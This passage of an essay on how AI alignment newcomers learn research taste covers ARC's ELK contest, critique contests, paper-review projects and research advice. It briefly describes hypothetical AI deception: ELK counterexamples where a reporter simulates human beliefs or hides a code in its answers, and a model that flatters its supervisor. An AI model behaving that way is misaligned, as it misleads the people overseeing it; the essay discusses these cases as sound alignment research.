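Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* counts 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It grouped most of the proposals into families by strategy and gave the counterexamples that defeated each one. These were some of the main families:

| Builder's strategy | Breaker's counterexample | Highest award |
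|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary more | The reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of randomness and invents a world that fits the footage | Honorable mention |
| Penalize reporters whose workings help to predict what people believe | The human simulator is scrambled, so nothing else can make use of its workings | Honorable mention |
| Reward reporters whose answers are useful to another AI | The reporter hides a code in its choice among answers that people can't check | Prize |
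| Require small changes in the world to produce small changes in the answers | The predictor describes the world in sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning | Prize |
| Limit how much of the predictor's activity the reporter can use | Working out what people will believe sometimes takes less information than working out the truth | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor adopts a new way of representing the world, and simulating people is the easiest way to cover it | Prize |

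Several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC. Most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Many ideas failed for the same few reasons, which supports the claim that difficulties recur. But the entrants all started from the same report and list of counterexamples, which probably pushed them toward similar ideas.

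ARC's list of counterexamples worked as a checklist. In a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two rough ideas that ARC thought its existing counterexamples already addressed, and asked why they didn't qualify. An answer would teach the entrant something specific and take ARC little effort.

There is also some evidence that people built on one another's ideas. ARC gave David Dalrymple a prize for a proposal he had made before the contest. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to come up with it if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri 25 percent of the prize money, based on the Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, because Dalrymple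 isn't there to use it, and half the value if it comes second, so the average is a quarter.

The contest also showed that a determined outsider could do well. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 proposals from 25 people and mentions that Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. Karnofsky had almost no formal technical education, although he had often discussed AI safety with Christiano. He spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on the contest and felt he understood the problem well enough to find flaws in the report. He didn't think his proposals were substantive progress on alignment, even though they met ARC's standard for a large prize.

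### Debating strengths and vulnerabilities

AI-Plans, a website for comparing and criticizing alignment plans, ran contests for the best critiques in August, September and December 2023. The site had collected more than 180 plans and papers by that autumn. Critics record a plan's strengths and vulnerabilities as separate entries, so they have to consider what is worth keeping. Kabir Kumar, the site's founder, reported that participants in the first contest submitted and refined more than 40 critiques, of which 11 reached the final. The second contest drew more than 70.

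The September contest had the most elaborate format. Participants first improved a shared list of common vulnerabilities and compiled a matching list of strengths. Each person then chose a few plans and labeled each one with up to five items from these lists, citing evidence from the text and giving their confidence as a percentage. In pairs, one partner defended a label and the other questioned it. They swapped sides the next day and later repeated the exercise with new partners. Participants also pointed out faulty logic and missing evidence in each other's arguments before expert judges chose the winners. The prize fund was $1,000, with $400 for first place.

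Swapping sides is a good idea because a participant who has spent a day insisting on a flaw then has to look for the best reply to it. The organizers also thought it would help people who knew less about a topic, since they could use their partner's arguments the next day and see how the partner answered them. The confidence percentages could have been just as useful if the judges had marked each label as right or wrong. Participants could then have checked whether the labels they gave 80 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time.

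AI-Plans also wanted to rank plans, putting those with the best strengths and fewest vulnerabilities at the top. The simplest score is the number of votes for a plan's strengths minus the number for its vulnerabilities, but it handles fatal flaws badly because votes measure whether people agree with an entry, not how much it matters. A plan with five minor strengths at four votes each and one fatal vulnerability at fifteen votes would score plus five, even though a builder and breaker would reject it.

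In December, the organizers gave small prizes for adding the most critiques, not counting any that other users voted below zero, and larger prizes for the best write-ups. The judges didn't know who had written each critique. They included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Ramana Kumar of DeepMind; Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had criticized theories of impact for interpretability earlier that year; and an anonymous researcher at a major AI company.

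Two of the critiques examined the same OpenAI paper on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a small model labels the data used to train a larger one. The small model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Momom2 and AIPanic praised the paper's clarity and experiments but called its chess test irrelevant and suspected the models had already seen some of the test material. Tetraspace's only objection was that the training can't guarantee honesty, because a model that tells the truth and one that flatters its supervisor give the same answers wherever the supervisor can judge correctly.

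The judges scored the two critiques out of ten:

| Judge | Momom2 and AIPanic | Tetraspace |
|---|---|---|
| Ramana Kumar | Accuracy 9, communication 9 | Communication 5 |
| Segerie | Accuracy 7, communication 7 | Accuracy 4.5, communication 4 |
| Soares | 2 overall | 3 overall |
| Anonymous judge | Accuracy 4, communication 6 | Accuracy 2, communication 3 |
| Mean of all scores | 6.3 | 3.6 |

Momom2 and AIPanic took third place in the contest. Soares was the only one of the four judges who preferred Tetraspace's critique to theirs. He thought theirs was superficial and wrong about chess. He thought Tetraspace was at least trying to address the deeper problem, but he wanted more on what changes as the larger model becomes much more capable. Segerie found Tetraspace's critique unclear. The anonymous judge thought Tetraspace used the wrong concepts and should have considered which kinds of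 behavior neural networks are most likely to learn. The same judge called Momom2 and AIPanic far too pessimistic, because the larger model hadn't simply copied the small one's errors, which the judge saw as evidence against the worry about human simulators.

Tetraspace's objection is essentially the human simulator again, so a difficulty from the 2021 report reappears in a critique of a 2023 paper, as the case for the exercise predicts. The critique did badly partly because of its writing, and the contest's scoring increased the effect. Judges who gave two scores counted twice as much as Soares, who gave one, and half of their weight went to communication. That is reasonable for a contest that wants readable critiques, but a participant who used the final score to improve their judgment could easily learn the wrong lesson.

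The judges' comments are more useful, if participants pay attention to where the judges conflict. Soares rated 14 of the 15 critiques that the organizers published, and his ratings averaged 2.5, with a high of 5. For a critique of a paper that proposed making AI safe through formal proofs, Segerie gave 8.5 for accuracy and Soares gave 0. Soares thought the critique had missed the real problem, which was that no provable statement about a highly capable program would convince him the program was safe.

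### Writing before reading

Other exercises need less organization. Richard Ngo published a few dozen alignment exercises, rated from one to three stars for difficulty. One two-star exercise is to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what a person wants by interacting with them, doesn't solve the alignment problem. Another is to write a proposal for ARC's contest. Ngo hadn't tried all the exercises himself, and he told readers to keep asking whether each one was useful.

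The first of these came with a link to an answer, which one reader found hard to follow because it made so many assumptions about agents and their goals. The reader argued instead that nobody is likely to train a superhuman system this way, because a person can teach it only as fast as they can demonstrate or explain what they want. The reader now had two objections and could compare their assumptions. Someone who had clicked on the answer first might have spent the time trying to understand it instead.

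Vivek Hebbar, a MATS mentor, wrote a longer set of problems in 2022 that also served as the application to work with him and Soares. For the main critique task, applicants chose an alignment proposal and a specific job for the AI, such as guarding a diamond, and described the training in as much detail as they could. They then picked two or three arguments from MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. They had to explain, in about 250 words per argument, what it meant for their proposal, whether it was valid, and what flaws or loopholes it had. Finally, they had to suggest a way around one of the arguments and say whether it would work.

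Hebbar also asked applicants to name the broadest class of proposals that their objections would rule out. This is the most direct practice in turning a fault in one plan into something they can look for in others, which is the skill that the case for peer critique depends on.

After OpenAI published its alignment plan in 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares were considering publishing their criticisms, and they asked readers to write down their own "unanchored thoughts" first, with the aim of making the MIRI post superfluous. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, wrote up the request. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan, which was to use AI systems to help align AI, but strongly approved of OpenAI for having one and publishing it. They wanted to know how much the field depended on them, and they hoped enough people would learn to find fatal flaws that no particular person would be needed.

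Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, is especially strong when the answer comes from someone well known. One commenter complained that people take MIRI seriously whatever it writes, which can stifle less established people who disagree. Writing a critique before hearing other people's can help a newcomer avoid anchoring, and it gives them a record of the flaws they found unaided, which they can check later.

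Independent lists can help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose one critic finds six flaws in a plan, another finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second critic found half of the first critic's six. If that critic finds about half of all flaws, their five are half of a total of about ten. Together the two have found eight, so roughly two remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

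If the second critic reads the first list before writing, repeats five of its six flaws and adds none, the estimate becomes 6 × 5 ÷ 5 = 6, and the plan seems to have no undiscovered flaws. Even when critics work independently, the estimate is usually too low because they tend to find the same obvious flaws. Similarly, agreement among entrants in ARC's contest is weak evidence of how many good ideas remained, because they had read the same report.

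### Whether the critics got better

These exercises produced some useful criticism. ARC, which is well placed to recognize new ideas about its own problem, found several. The evidence from AI-Plans is weaker. Some judges rated some critiques highly, but they scored accuracy and communication, not whether a critique led anyone to change a plan. Most of the December critiques also addressed finished papers, whose authors had less reason to change anything than a fellow with a draft.

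Evidence that participants became better judges is much harder to find. One contestant, who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, later wrote that most of the contest's value had come from seeing the builder and breaker method in action. A friend who came to Berkeley to work on the problem with this contestant later took a research position at Anthropic. The contest may well have helped both careers, but this doesn't show that anyone became better at telling good plans from bad ones.

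Doing well could also reflect ability people already had. An ARC researcher said that a technically trained newcomer who produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours would probably be a pretty good fit for alignment research, and expected many existing researchers to manage it in under an hour. The researcher was treating the contest as a test of aptitude, as Hebbar did with his problems, and a test can measure aptitude well without teaching anything.

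Comparing contestants' early and late entries wouldn't settle the matter either, because ARC acknowledged that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. At AI-Plans, the judges changed between contests. A fairer test would have participants look for known but undisclosed counterexamples in one set of plans before the exercise and in a comparable set afterward. Both sets should include plans that experts have tried and failed to break; otherwise participants could do well by objecting to everything.

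### Learning one school's objections

A breaker might also learn only what a particular group of researchers likes to object to. ARC said working on its problem was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". The Berkeley contestant who praised the method thought the excitement around the contest, with its weekend retreats and lunchtime discussions, might have made people's thinking less independent. Hebbar's applicants started from Yudkowsky's list and wrote for Soares, who had firm views on which problems were central. In the AI-Plans contest, Soares repeatedly marked critiques down for ignoring the ways AI could kill everyone.

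A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* complained more specifically that builders who treat every speculative danger as real end up considering only a tiny, contorted set of the possible solutions and may lose touch with the actual problem. In the commenter's example, developers reward a model for approaching a diamond. A breaker objects that the model might learn to pursue the reward itself, so the builder abandons simple reward training for something much more complicated. The commenter wanted researchers to investigate which training conditions would make the model learn each goal, since experiments on current systems could narrow this down.

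The reply was that the builder is allowed to make this argument. A counterexample should lower an idea's priority without ruling it out, and researchers can return to the idea when the alternatives look worse. The builder can also claim only that a plan will probably work, and an unlikely counterexample doesn't refute that claim. If people treat counterexamples as final, the problem might be how they play the game.

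That is a better defense of the method than of the training. Newcomers learn from the exercise as it is actually run, and ARC's contest rewarded proposals that got past a fixed list of worst cases. Entrants could argue that one of those cases was impossible, but there was no obvious reward for running an experiment to find out how likely it was. Someone could leave with a precise understanding of ARC's counterexamples and little idea of which ones matter for the systems that companies are building.

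Standard objections are still useful to someone who knows where they come from. A newcomer who has never heard of the human simulator won't think to test a probe on common misconceptions. A program can make these objections harder to recite by requiring the breaker to describe a specific case and name the assumption it depends on, and by finding a second breaker who rejects that assumption. Soares and the anonymous judge would be a suitable pair. In the probe example, the builder should then run the misconceptions test, because its result could surprise either of them.

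## The case for reviewing published papers

A published paper reports finished experiments, and if it is a few years old, other researchers have probably tried to build on it. A newcomer can write down a judgment of the paper and then check it against what happened, whereas nobody knows yet whether the project in a peer's draft will work. This check is closer to a real test of taste than a mentor's score out of ten. Reviewing published papers also takes up nobody else's time. If a careful review takes two days, a newcomer could study a dozen experts' choices of question and method in about five weeks, less than half the length of a typical fellowship.

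### Red-teaming as a training exercise

In *Red teaming papers as an EA training exercise?*, Zhang (2021) suggested that people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, look for mistakes and half-truths in work the movement relies on as training. The suggested targets included AI safety papers, Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, popular forum posts and the impact assessments of leading EA organizations. Zhang expected this to improve the research, increase trust in past work, and reduce research debt, the backlog of work that is hard to build on because nobody has checked or explained it well.

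These benefits go mostly to people who use the research. The trainee benefits from having to follow an argument closely enough to find where it could fail. Finding a serious error is a contribution, and even without one the trainee comes to understand a work that senior people consider important.

Zhang compared the idea to Jepsen, a project that tests the stability of database systems. But an engineer can show that a database has lost a record, while someone criticizing a forecast or a conceptual argument often has only another argument to offer. Inexperienced critics will also raise false alarms. If 20 trainees report three flaws each and one in ten is real, the authors have to answer 54 mistaken objections to learn about six errors. A mentor could filter the objections first, but mentors also have little time.

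Max Räuker and others proposed red-teaming fellowships in February 2022, according to the reading list in EA Forum's *red teaming*. That spring, Training for Good ran a smaller version, the Red Team Challenge. It planned to teach participants the method in a two- to three-hour workshop, then give teams of two to four people four weeks to criticize one important idea, which they could pick from a list or choose themselves. Each person would spend about 16 hours on it, two to three times what MATS allows for a research plan. The organizers encouraged teams to publish their critiques, and a panel of experienced researchers would give every team feedback and select a winner.

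The Challenge was open to people with no research experience, although the organizers designed it for those who had already spent about 30 hours on EA. Sixteen hours is enough to check the main sources behind one claim but probably not to rerun an experiment, so a team red-teaming a technical paper would mostly have to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### What a good review asks

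*The hard part isn’t noticing when papers are bad* complains that critics spend too much effort on finding dunks and too little on assessing a paper's core claims. It recommends that critics understand a paper well enough to summarize it in a way the authors would agree with, and that they rarely dwell on typos, formatting or missing citations. A reviewer can apply this advice by answering four questions in order:

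1. What does the paper claim?
2. What would the evidence look like if the claim were false?
3. Which flaw, if it is real, would change the conclusion?
4. What experiment should come next?

Suppose the paper behind the newcomer's replication project reports that its probe catches 90 percent of a model's lies. The authors might mean only that the probe separates true from false statements in their test set, or they might mean the much stronger claim that it can warn a company that its model is deceiving people. Many disputes about papers are really about which of these kinds of claim the authors meant, so the reviewer should settle that before criticizing anything.

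The second question tests how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a probe that really detects deception would have an 80 percent chance of producing the published 90 percent success rate, and a probe that only detects statements people consider false would have a 70 percent chance. A reader who began with even odds should now be 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 percent, confident that the probe detects deception. The published result is weak evidence for deception detection because it is almost as likely under the other explanation.

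To answer the third question, the reviewer can imagine each flaw fixed and ask whether anyone would then act differently. The paper might omit a relevant citation, test only 200 statements, and use only lies that any reader would recognize. Testing 400 statements might move the success rate by a few points, which wouldn't change a company's decision. Using a test set in which people and the model disagree could reduce the rate to almost zero. Of the three flaws, only the choice of lies threatens the conclusion, though the small sample is easier to notice.

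That flaw also suggests the next experiment, the test on common misconceptions. If a real deception detector would pass with 80 percent probability and one that detects something else with 10 percent, a pass would raise the probability that the detector is real from 50 percent to about 89 percent. A reviewer who can't think of an experiment whose result would change their opinion may dislike the paper without having a real objection.

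In *Fake Journal Club*, Gwern proposes deliberately inserting errors into research articles for students to find, so that their critiques can be checked against known errors. Most researchers learn to question papers informally, by watching a mentor or attending a journal club, which he considers slow and largely implicit. A teacher who also includes unaltered articles can count false alarms. The weakness is that students practice noticing errors, which may be easier than judging how much each error matters. A teacher could address this by planting one harmless error and one fatal error in the same paper and asking students which is which.

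### Three reviewers on the Alignment Forum

In 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried reviewing posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, to see what peer review might look like in the field. *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* collects the results. The three asked readers to suggest posts and give a reason for each, and they accepted any research output, including speculative work. For the first two reviews, they had asked people what they wanted reviewed. One researcher offered several posts he was fairly confident in and wanted others to try to refute.

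*Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, the first in the series, lists three things the reviewers hoped to learn: how much useful feedback people could produce simply by treating review as part of their job, which kinds of review would help, and whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work. The last question matters a great deal to newcomers, who usually know less than the author.

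In the post under review, Daniel Kokotajlo asked what people could build with the methods of 2020 and twelve more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computing power. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so twelve is a factor of a trillion. He answered that they could probably build transformative AI, which would have enormous effects on society, and argued that anyone who agreed should expect such AI sooner. A well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra gave only a 50 percent chance that twelve extra orders of magnitude would be enough.

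The reviewers summarized the post, asked whether it succeeded on its own terms, assessed its relevance to the field and suggested further work. They found the scenarios worrying and mostly persuasive. They mainly objected that Kokotajlo never defended his central premise, that so much computing power could become available soon. They added that the premise was even less plausible because bandwidth improves much more slowly than computing power.

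Kokotajlo replied that he didn't believe this premise. The trillionfold increase was a thought experiment. One of the reviewers reread the post and traced part of the misunderstanding to one word. Kokotajlo had written that most of the probability should lie "by" a certain amount of computing power, and the reviewer had read "at". Slow growth in bandwidth may be a problem for anyone trying to build such a computer, but it didn't affect the argument. The reviewers could have avoided the misunderstanding by sending Kokotajlo their summary before writing the criticism.

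In the discussion under the review, the reviewer then raised a much better objection, asking why showing that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough should make anyone more confident about six. Describing a way to make a product for a trillion dollars gives no reason to think it can be made for a million.

Suppose a reader gives a 20 percent chance that six extra orders of magnitude are enough, 30 percent that it takes seven to twelve, and 50 percent that it takes more than twelve. Suppose the post then persuades the reader to cut the 50 percent to 20. As a first approximation, Kokotajlo would scale up the other two in proportion, to 32 and 48 percent. The chance that six is enough would rise by more than half, even though the post never discussed that case.

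Another participant answered with a game involving two coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin is heads, 2 if it is tails and the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50, 25 and 25 percent. If the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and scores of 1 and 2 are equally likely because the coins are independent. Scaling up their original chances in proportion would wrongly give 67 and 33 percent. Similarly, a reader's 20 percent for six orders of magnitude might depend entirely on some approach that the post didn't address. That estimate would then stay at 20 percent, and the middle range would rise to 60.

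Kokotajlo conceded that readers have some idea which possibilities the evidence affects. But he argued that anyone who put 60 percent on the range from seven to twelve was overconfident, because it made little sense to consider eleven so much more likely than thirteen. Neither side fully persuaded the other, but they had identified the assumption they disagreed on. A newcomer would learn more from this exchange than from the review that started it.

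Perret wrote the second review, which covered Abram Demski's research agenda on how AI systems could learn norms from human feedback when no single piece of feedback is fully reliable. Demski's main example was language, where people learn correct usage without ever seeing a complete set of rules. Perret objected that language has no single correct usage, found one section too technical for the rest of the post, and noted that Demski hadn't argued in the post that the agenda's goals were critical for safety. A better example and a separate technical post would fix the first two problems without changing the agenda. The third could have affected whether the agenda was worth pursuing, although Perret acknowledged that Demski had supplied the missing argument in a later post.

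### Whether reviewers catch anything

In a discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts*, Rohin Shah was skeptical of such review projects. He said that much alignment writing was confused or asserted points without arguing for them, but he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he considered unlikely. He also expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, but he would usually find comments on the details more useful.

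One reply was that reviewers can help even if they make as many mistakes as authors, as long as they make different ones. If an author has overlooked ten flaws, a reviewer who would miss seven of them still finds three. Shah agreed that he had overstated his case, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. The replies to Kokotajlo partly support Shah, because the written review misread the argument and the most useful criticism came only after the author had corrected the misreading.

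Another participant suggested splitting reviews into sections on importance and details. Separating the two would be good practice for a newcomer. Someone who thinks interpretability is a dead end should still be able to recognize when an interpretability paper's experiment supports its claim.

Shah already gave many authors feedback in private. He guessed that publishing it would take about ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard. Newcomers have more time to write public feedback. They could also learn a lot from what experts write in private, but experts have little reason to publish it.

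### A public claim to practice on

The Unjournal organizes public evaluations of research without publishing the research itself. It has evaluated a survey of experts on safety practices at AI companies and a forecasting tournament on existential risks. A newcomer can evaluate one of these works before reading what the evaluators wrote. In *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), The Unjournal admitted that it still had no clear strategy after more than a year of tracking AI safety, and it asked whether to cover technical work as well. It also considered auditing *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which the philosopher Toby Ord published in October 2025. As of April 2026, nobody had independently audited Ord's chain of numbers, so auditing it is a good exercise, even though the work is about AI progress rather than alignment.

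Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. It usually follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Ord inferred that RL needs vastly more computing power than pre-training to achieve a similar improvement, and that RL may be near an "effective limit". These claims are separate, and the second matters more for predicting how quickly AI will improve.

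Ord's evidence came from comparing the slopes of lines in charts whose axes were missing numbers. Suppose performance rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in computing power, and the RL line is one third as steep as the pre-training line. An improvement that takes 100 times more computing power in pre-training then takes 100³, or a million, times more in RL. If the RL line is half as steep, the figure is 100², or 10,000. RL looks inefficient in both cases, but a modest mistake about what the axes show can change the figure a hundredfold. A 5 percent error in the ratio of the slopes would only double it, so a reviewer should worry much more about the missing numbers than about the exact position of each point.

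The claim of a limit is easier to challenge, because a chart of one company's training would flatten in the same way whether RL itself was nearing a limit or only that company's recipe was. According to The Unjournal's summary, later papers found that performance follows an S-shaped curve whose ceiling can move, that the results depend on the recipe, and that one new method appears to improve past earlier plateaus. David Manheim also argued in a published critique that the paradox in Ord's account of scaling can be resolved mathematically. Ord has since described his prediction as "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which can be checked against later results.

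The next experiment could be to fit both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the early part of several training runs and see which better predicts the rest. The runs should use different recipes, and their plots should have labeled axes. A newcomer could do this with published data in a week or two, and the result would be useful either way.

### A journal that pays for reviews

In the discussion of alignment reviews, one participant imagined a journal that paid for careful reviews and returned them within two weeks. The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, adopts much of this idea. Its founders argue that existing journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment, that conference reviewers are rushed, and that readers on online forums closely examine only a few popular posts.

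The Alignment Journal concentrates on theory and principles. A paper's main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The journal welcomes failed attempts and refutations if they teach something general, but its editors will decline most benchmark papers without sending them to reviewers. Of the newcomer's three possible projects at the start, the theoretical one fits best. The replication might qualify if it refuted a general claim about probes, and the benchmark almost certainly wouldn't.

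Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who studies how AI systems can learn people's goals, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI agents. Paul Christiano is one of seven advisers, who don't normally handle papers. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay manage the journal.

Reviewers for the Alignment Journal judge whether a paper is correct, whether it offers insight, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. That last judgment is close to research taste. Reviewers don't have to explain how the work would help avert a catastrophe, because the journal doubts that a journal can assess long-term effects on the world with much confidence, so reviewing for it would give little practice in evaluating theories of impact.

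Editors recruit reviewers from across the research community, with help from AI recommendations, and normally invite at most one reviewer suggested by an author. The journal also lists the papers under review so that researchers can volunteer for one that interests them. It expects to pay about $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one proposed formula, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that total for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600.

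For training, the money matters less than the judgment of whether each review was excellent, because reviewers rarely get that kind of feedback. They would learn from it only if the editor explained the decision, and they could learn the wrong thing if authors, who may also help rate the reviews, preferred favorable ones. The founders list this suspicion among the possible drawbacks and say that if the payments do harm, they will change or drop them.

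For each accepted paper, one reviewer will write a public "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs for an extra $300. It should describe the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and say who would benefit from reading it. The discussion between authors and reviewers is confidential, but the journal's tentative policy lets reviewers adapt their own comments and post them publicly. The journal will publish the names of accepted papers' reviewers by default. The founders tried reviewer abstracts at a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY and found very little conflict between authors and reviewers over them. A newcomer could write their own abstract for a paper and then compare it with the published one, as they might with an evaluation from The Unjournal.

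The journal had not reached that stage when it announced its editors. It was only starting to invite selected authors to submit papers, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Anyone could register as a possible reviewer, but editors would assess volunteers on research expertise. A fellow with a strong background in a neighboring field such as learning theory might be useful immediately, while someone with no research record will probably have to practice on their own.

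### Reviewing alongside AI

The Alignment Journal will let reviewers use AI tools and may buy a specialized AI report on each paper for about $30. It expects to show reviewers this report only after they have submitted their own. The founders accept that this could waste some time, since the AI may raise points reviewers would have wanted to address, but they think it is worse for every reviewer to anchor on the same report. For someone in training, the delay has the same benefits as writing a critique before reading anyone else's.

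The founders also describe a large trial at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, and by an especially wide margin on finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at assessing novelty and significance, and they tended to nitpick. Only 13.8 percent of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. If AI can list a paper's technical errors for a dollar, newcomers should spend more of their practice deciding which errors matter.

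Even there, the human advantage may be small. The Unjournal's project *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* compares the research taste of AI models with that of people. In very preliminary results from 33 to 45 papers, the strongest models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as the humans agreed with one another. The samples are too small to be conclusive. The result also shows that an expert's published rating is a noisy standard for checking one's own judgment.

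### What a published paper leaves out

Reviewing published papers gives a distorted picture of how often ideas work. Suppose 20 percent of ideas succeed, and researchers publish 90 percent of the successes but only 10 percent of the failures. Out of 100 ideas, they would publish 18 successes and 8 failures, so 69 percent of the published ideas would have worked. A newcomer who learned the odds from those papers would be far too optimistic about their next project. If the Alignment Journal succeeds in attracting negative results, it could reduce this distortion a little.

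Papers also leave out most of the decisions that require taste. A typical paper doesn't mention the projects the team considered first, the experiments they abandoned, or the result that made them change the question. By the time a reviewer sees it, the authors have chosen a problem, found a method that produces a result, and written an introduction that makes both choices look natural. The reviewer therefore gets no practice in deciding what to study.

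A newcomer can recover some of this practice by reading only a paper's introduction and methods, then writing down the result they expect and what they would have done instead. The team's alternatives are harder to reconstruct, because even predicting the result perfectly wouldn't tell the newcomer whether the team had a better project available. The newcomer would have to ask the authors what else they considered and why they dropped it.

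## The case that judgment comes from doing research

Someone running a project has to make the decisions that published papers leave out, often several in a week. Some researchers conclude that people learn judgment mainly by doing research, and that plans and critiques can at most speed this up. The newcomer with the lie-detecting probe could write an excellent plan without knowing that the probe's success rate changes a lot when someone rewords the questions, but might discover this on the first day of running it.

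### Touching reality

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan advises people in machine learning to touch reality as soon as possible in his collection of short essays, *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*. By this he means running an experiment that could prove a belief wrong, or stating an idea precisely enough to prove nontrivial theorems about it. Writing code doesn't count by itself, because the point is to get concrete feedback on the idea.

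In 2022, Chan talked with many newcomers to AI safety, including MATS fellows. A typical newcomer had read a few machine learning papers and a moderate number of forum posts, and was trying to combine several ideas they had just learned into an ambitious project. Such a project needs all of those ideas to work as published, and Chan thought the ideas often wouldn't.

Chan had learned this from two of his early projects. Starting in late 2016, he spent a month on a language model built around the tree-shaped structure of sentences, mostly cleaning up code. Trees turned out to be the wrong way to model language, and he thinks he would have noticed much sooner if he had tried small models on simple artificial tasks. He later joined a project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI that used Bayesian neural networks, which represent their own uncertainty, to decide what to ask people about their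 values. Impressive papers by well-known professors had made the method look reliable. The project took several months and came to nothing. A few months later, an engineer at the center found that many of these algorithms, including the one Chan's team had used, often failed on toy problems with only four dimensions.

A written plan probably wouldn't have saved the second project. Many people at the center were as enthusiastic about Bayesian networks as Chan was, so a mentor there would have approved the plan. Working on a toy problem for an afternoon could have exposed the fault.

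Chan thinks newcomers put off experiments mainly because experiments involve tedious work, while thinking about and discussing ideas is fun. One reader agreed, describing experiments that took one to three hours and gave really useful results after days or weeks of delay. This is a reason to be suspicious of long proposals, since writing one can look like work while delaying a test of the idea.

His remedies are compatible with a short plan, though. He recommends finding whatever is most likely to make the project fail and testing that first, as the newcomer did by asking safety staff about the probe before building anything. He also recommends replacing difficult components with simple stand-ins. For instance, a researcher designing a debate between language models could have people debate in their place to see whether the format works at all.

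Quick experiments can mislead too. Another researcher warned Chan that improvements on toy examples often fail to carry over to realistic ones in deep learning, and recommended spending almost no time on toy experiments when an idea is mainly empirical. For example, the newcomer's benchmark for behavior when nobody is watching might find nothing in a tiny model that can't tell whether anyone is watching, which would be very little evidence about larger models.

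Chan wrote most of the essays in about three hours each, and he tells readers not to take them too seriously because some people need the opposite advice. He thinks researchers in universities and companies more often make the opposite mistake of running experiments without trying to explain how their systems work. In December 2024 he still thought the core advice was right, but newcomers needed it less because the field had become much more empirical.

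### Fast lessons and slow ones

Neel Nanda thinks people can learn research taste but that it takes a long time. He uses the term more broadly than most, to include deciding which odd results to pursue, which experiment would separate two explanations, and which claim a write-up should focus on, as well as choosing a problem. He compares learning taste to training a neural network, which performs poorly at first and needs a great many varied examples. Most of a researcher's examples have to come from doing research.

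These decisions differ in how quickly a researcher finds out whether they were right. A researcher may notice a misread plot within minutes and will usually notice a badly designed experiment within days, but a poor choice of problem can take months or years to recognize. If a fellow gets one experimental result every two working days, a twelve-week project provides thirty results that each test a small decision, but only one test of whether the project was worth choosing.

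Those thirty results help more with choosing the next project if judgment is one general skill than if it is several separate ones. Nanda thinks it is fairly general, and that improving in one area often helps in others because the researcher gains better concepts and more knowledge of the field. If he is right, doing research trains taste much faster than the number of finished projects suggests. Otherwise, a fellow could become very good at designing experiments but still choose projects that nobody needs.

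He advises beginners to rely on mentors or established research directions for the big choices and to concentrate at first on coding, experiments and clear explanations. Another reason for this order is that finished projects teach more about taste to people who already have good technique. Suppose a newcomer thinks an idea has an even chance of being good, and that they would succeed with a good idea 60 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent. If the project fails, the chance that the idea was good falls only to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8), or 33 percent, because the newcomer may have carried it out badly. For an expert who succeeds with good ideas 90 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent, the same failure would reduce that chance to 11 percent.

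Nanda isn't opposed to learning without running experiments, and he says mentors perhaps speed up learning more than anything else. He suggests that before researchers ask a mentor which of two experiments to run, they predict the answer and the reasons for it, then investigate any surprise and repeat the mentor's argument back in their own words. But he thinks people tend to become confident well before their intuitions are any good, and that some of those he mentors become far too attached to flawed ideas and handle criticism badly. Watching a few exciting ideas fail tends to help them a lot. The result of a fellow's own experiment is harder to dismiss than a mentor's rating of three out of ten, which the fellow can put down to the mentor's bad taste.

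Neither Chan nor Nanda compared people who learned mostly by doing research with people who did more exercises. Their evidence is their own careers and the newcomers they have met, and a researcher who succeeded through practice will naturally credit practice.

### Many poor opinions or one good result

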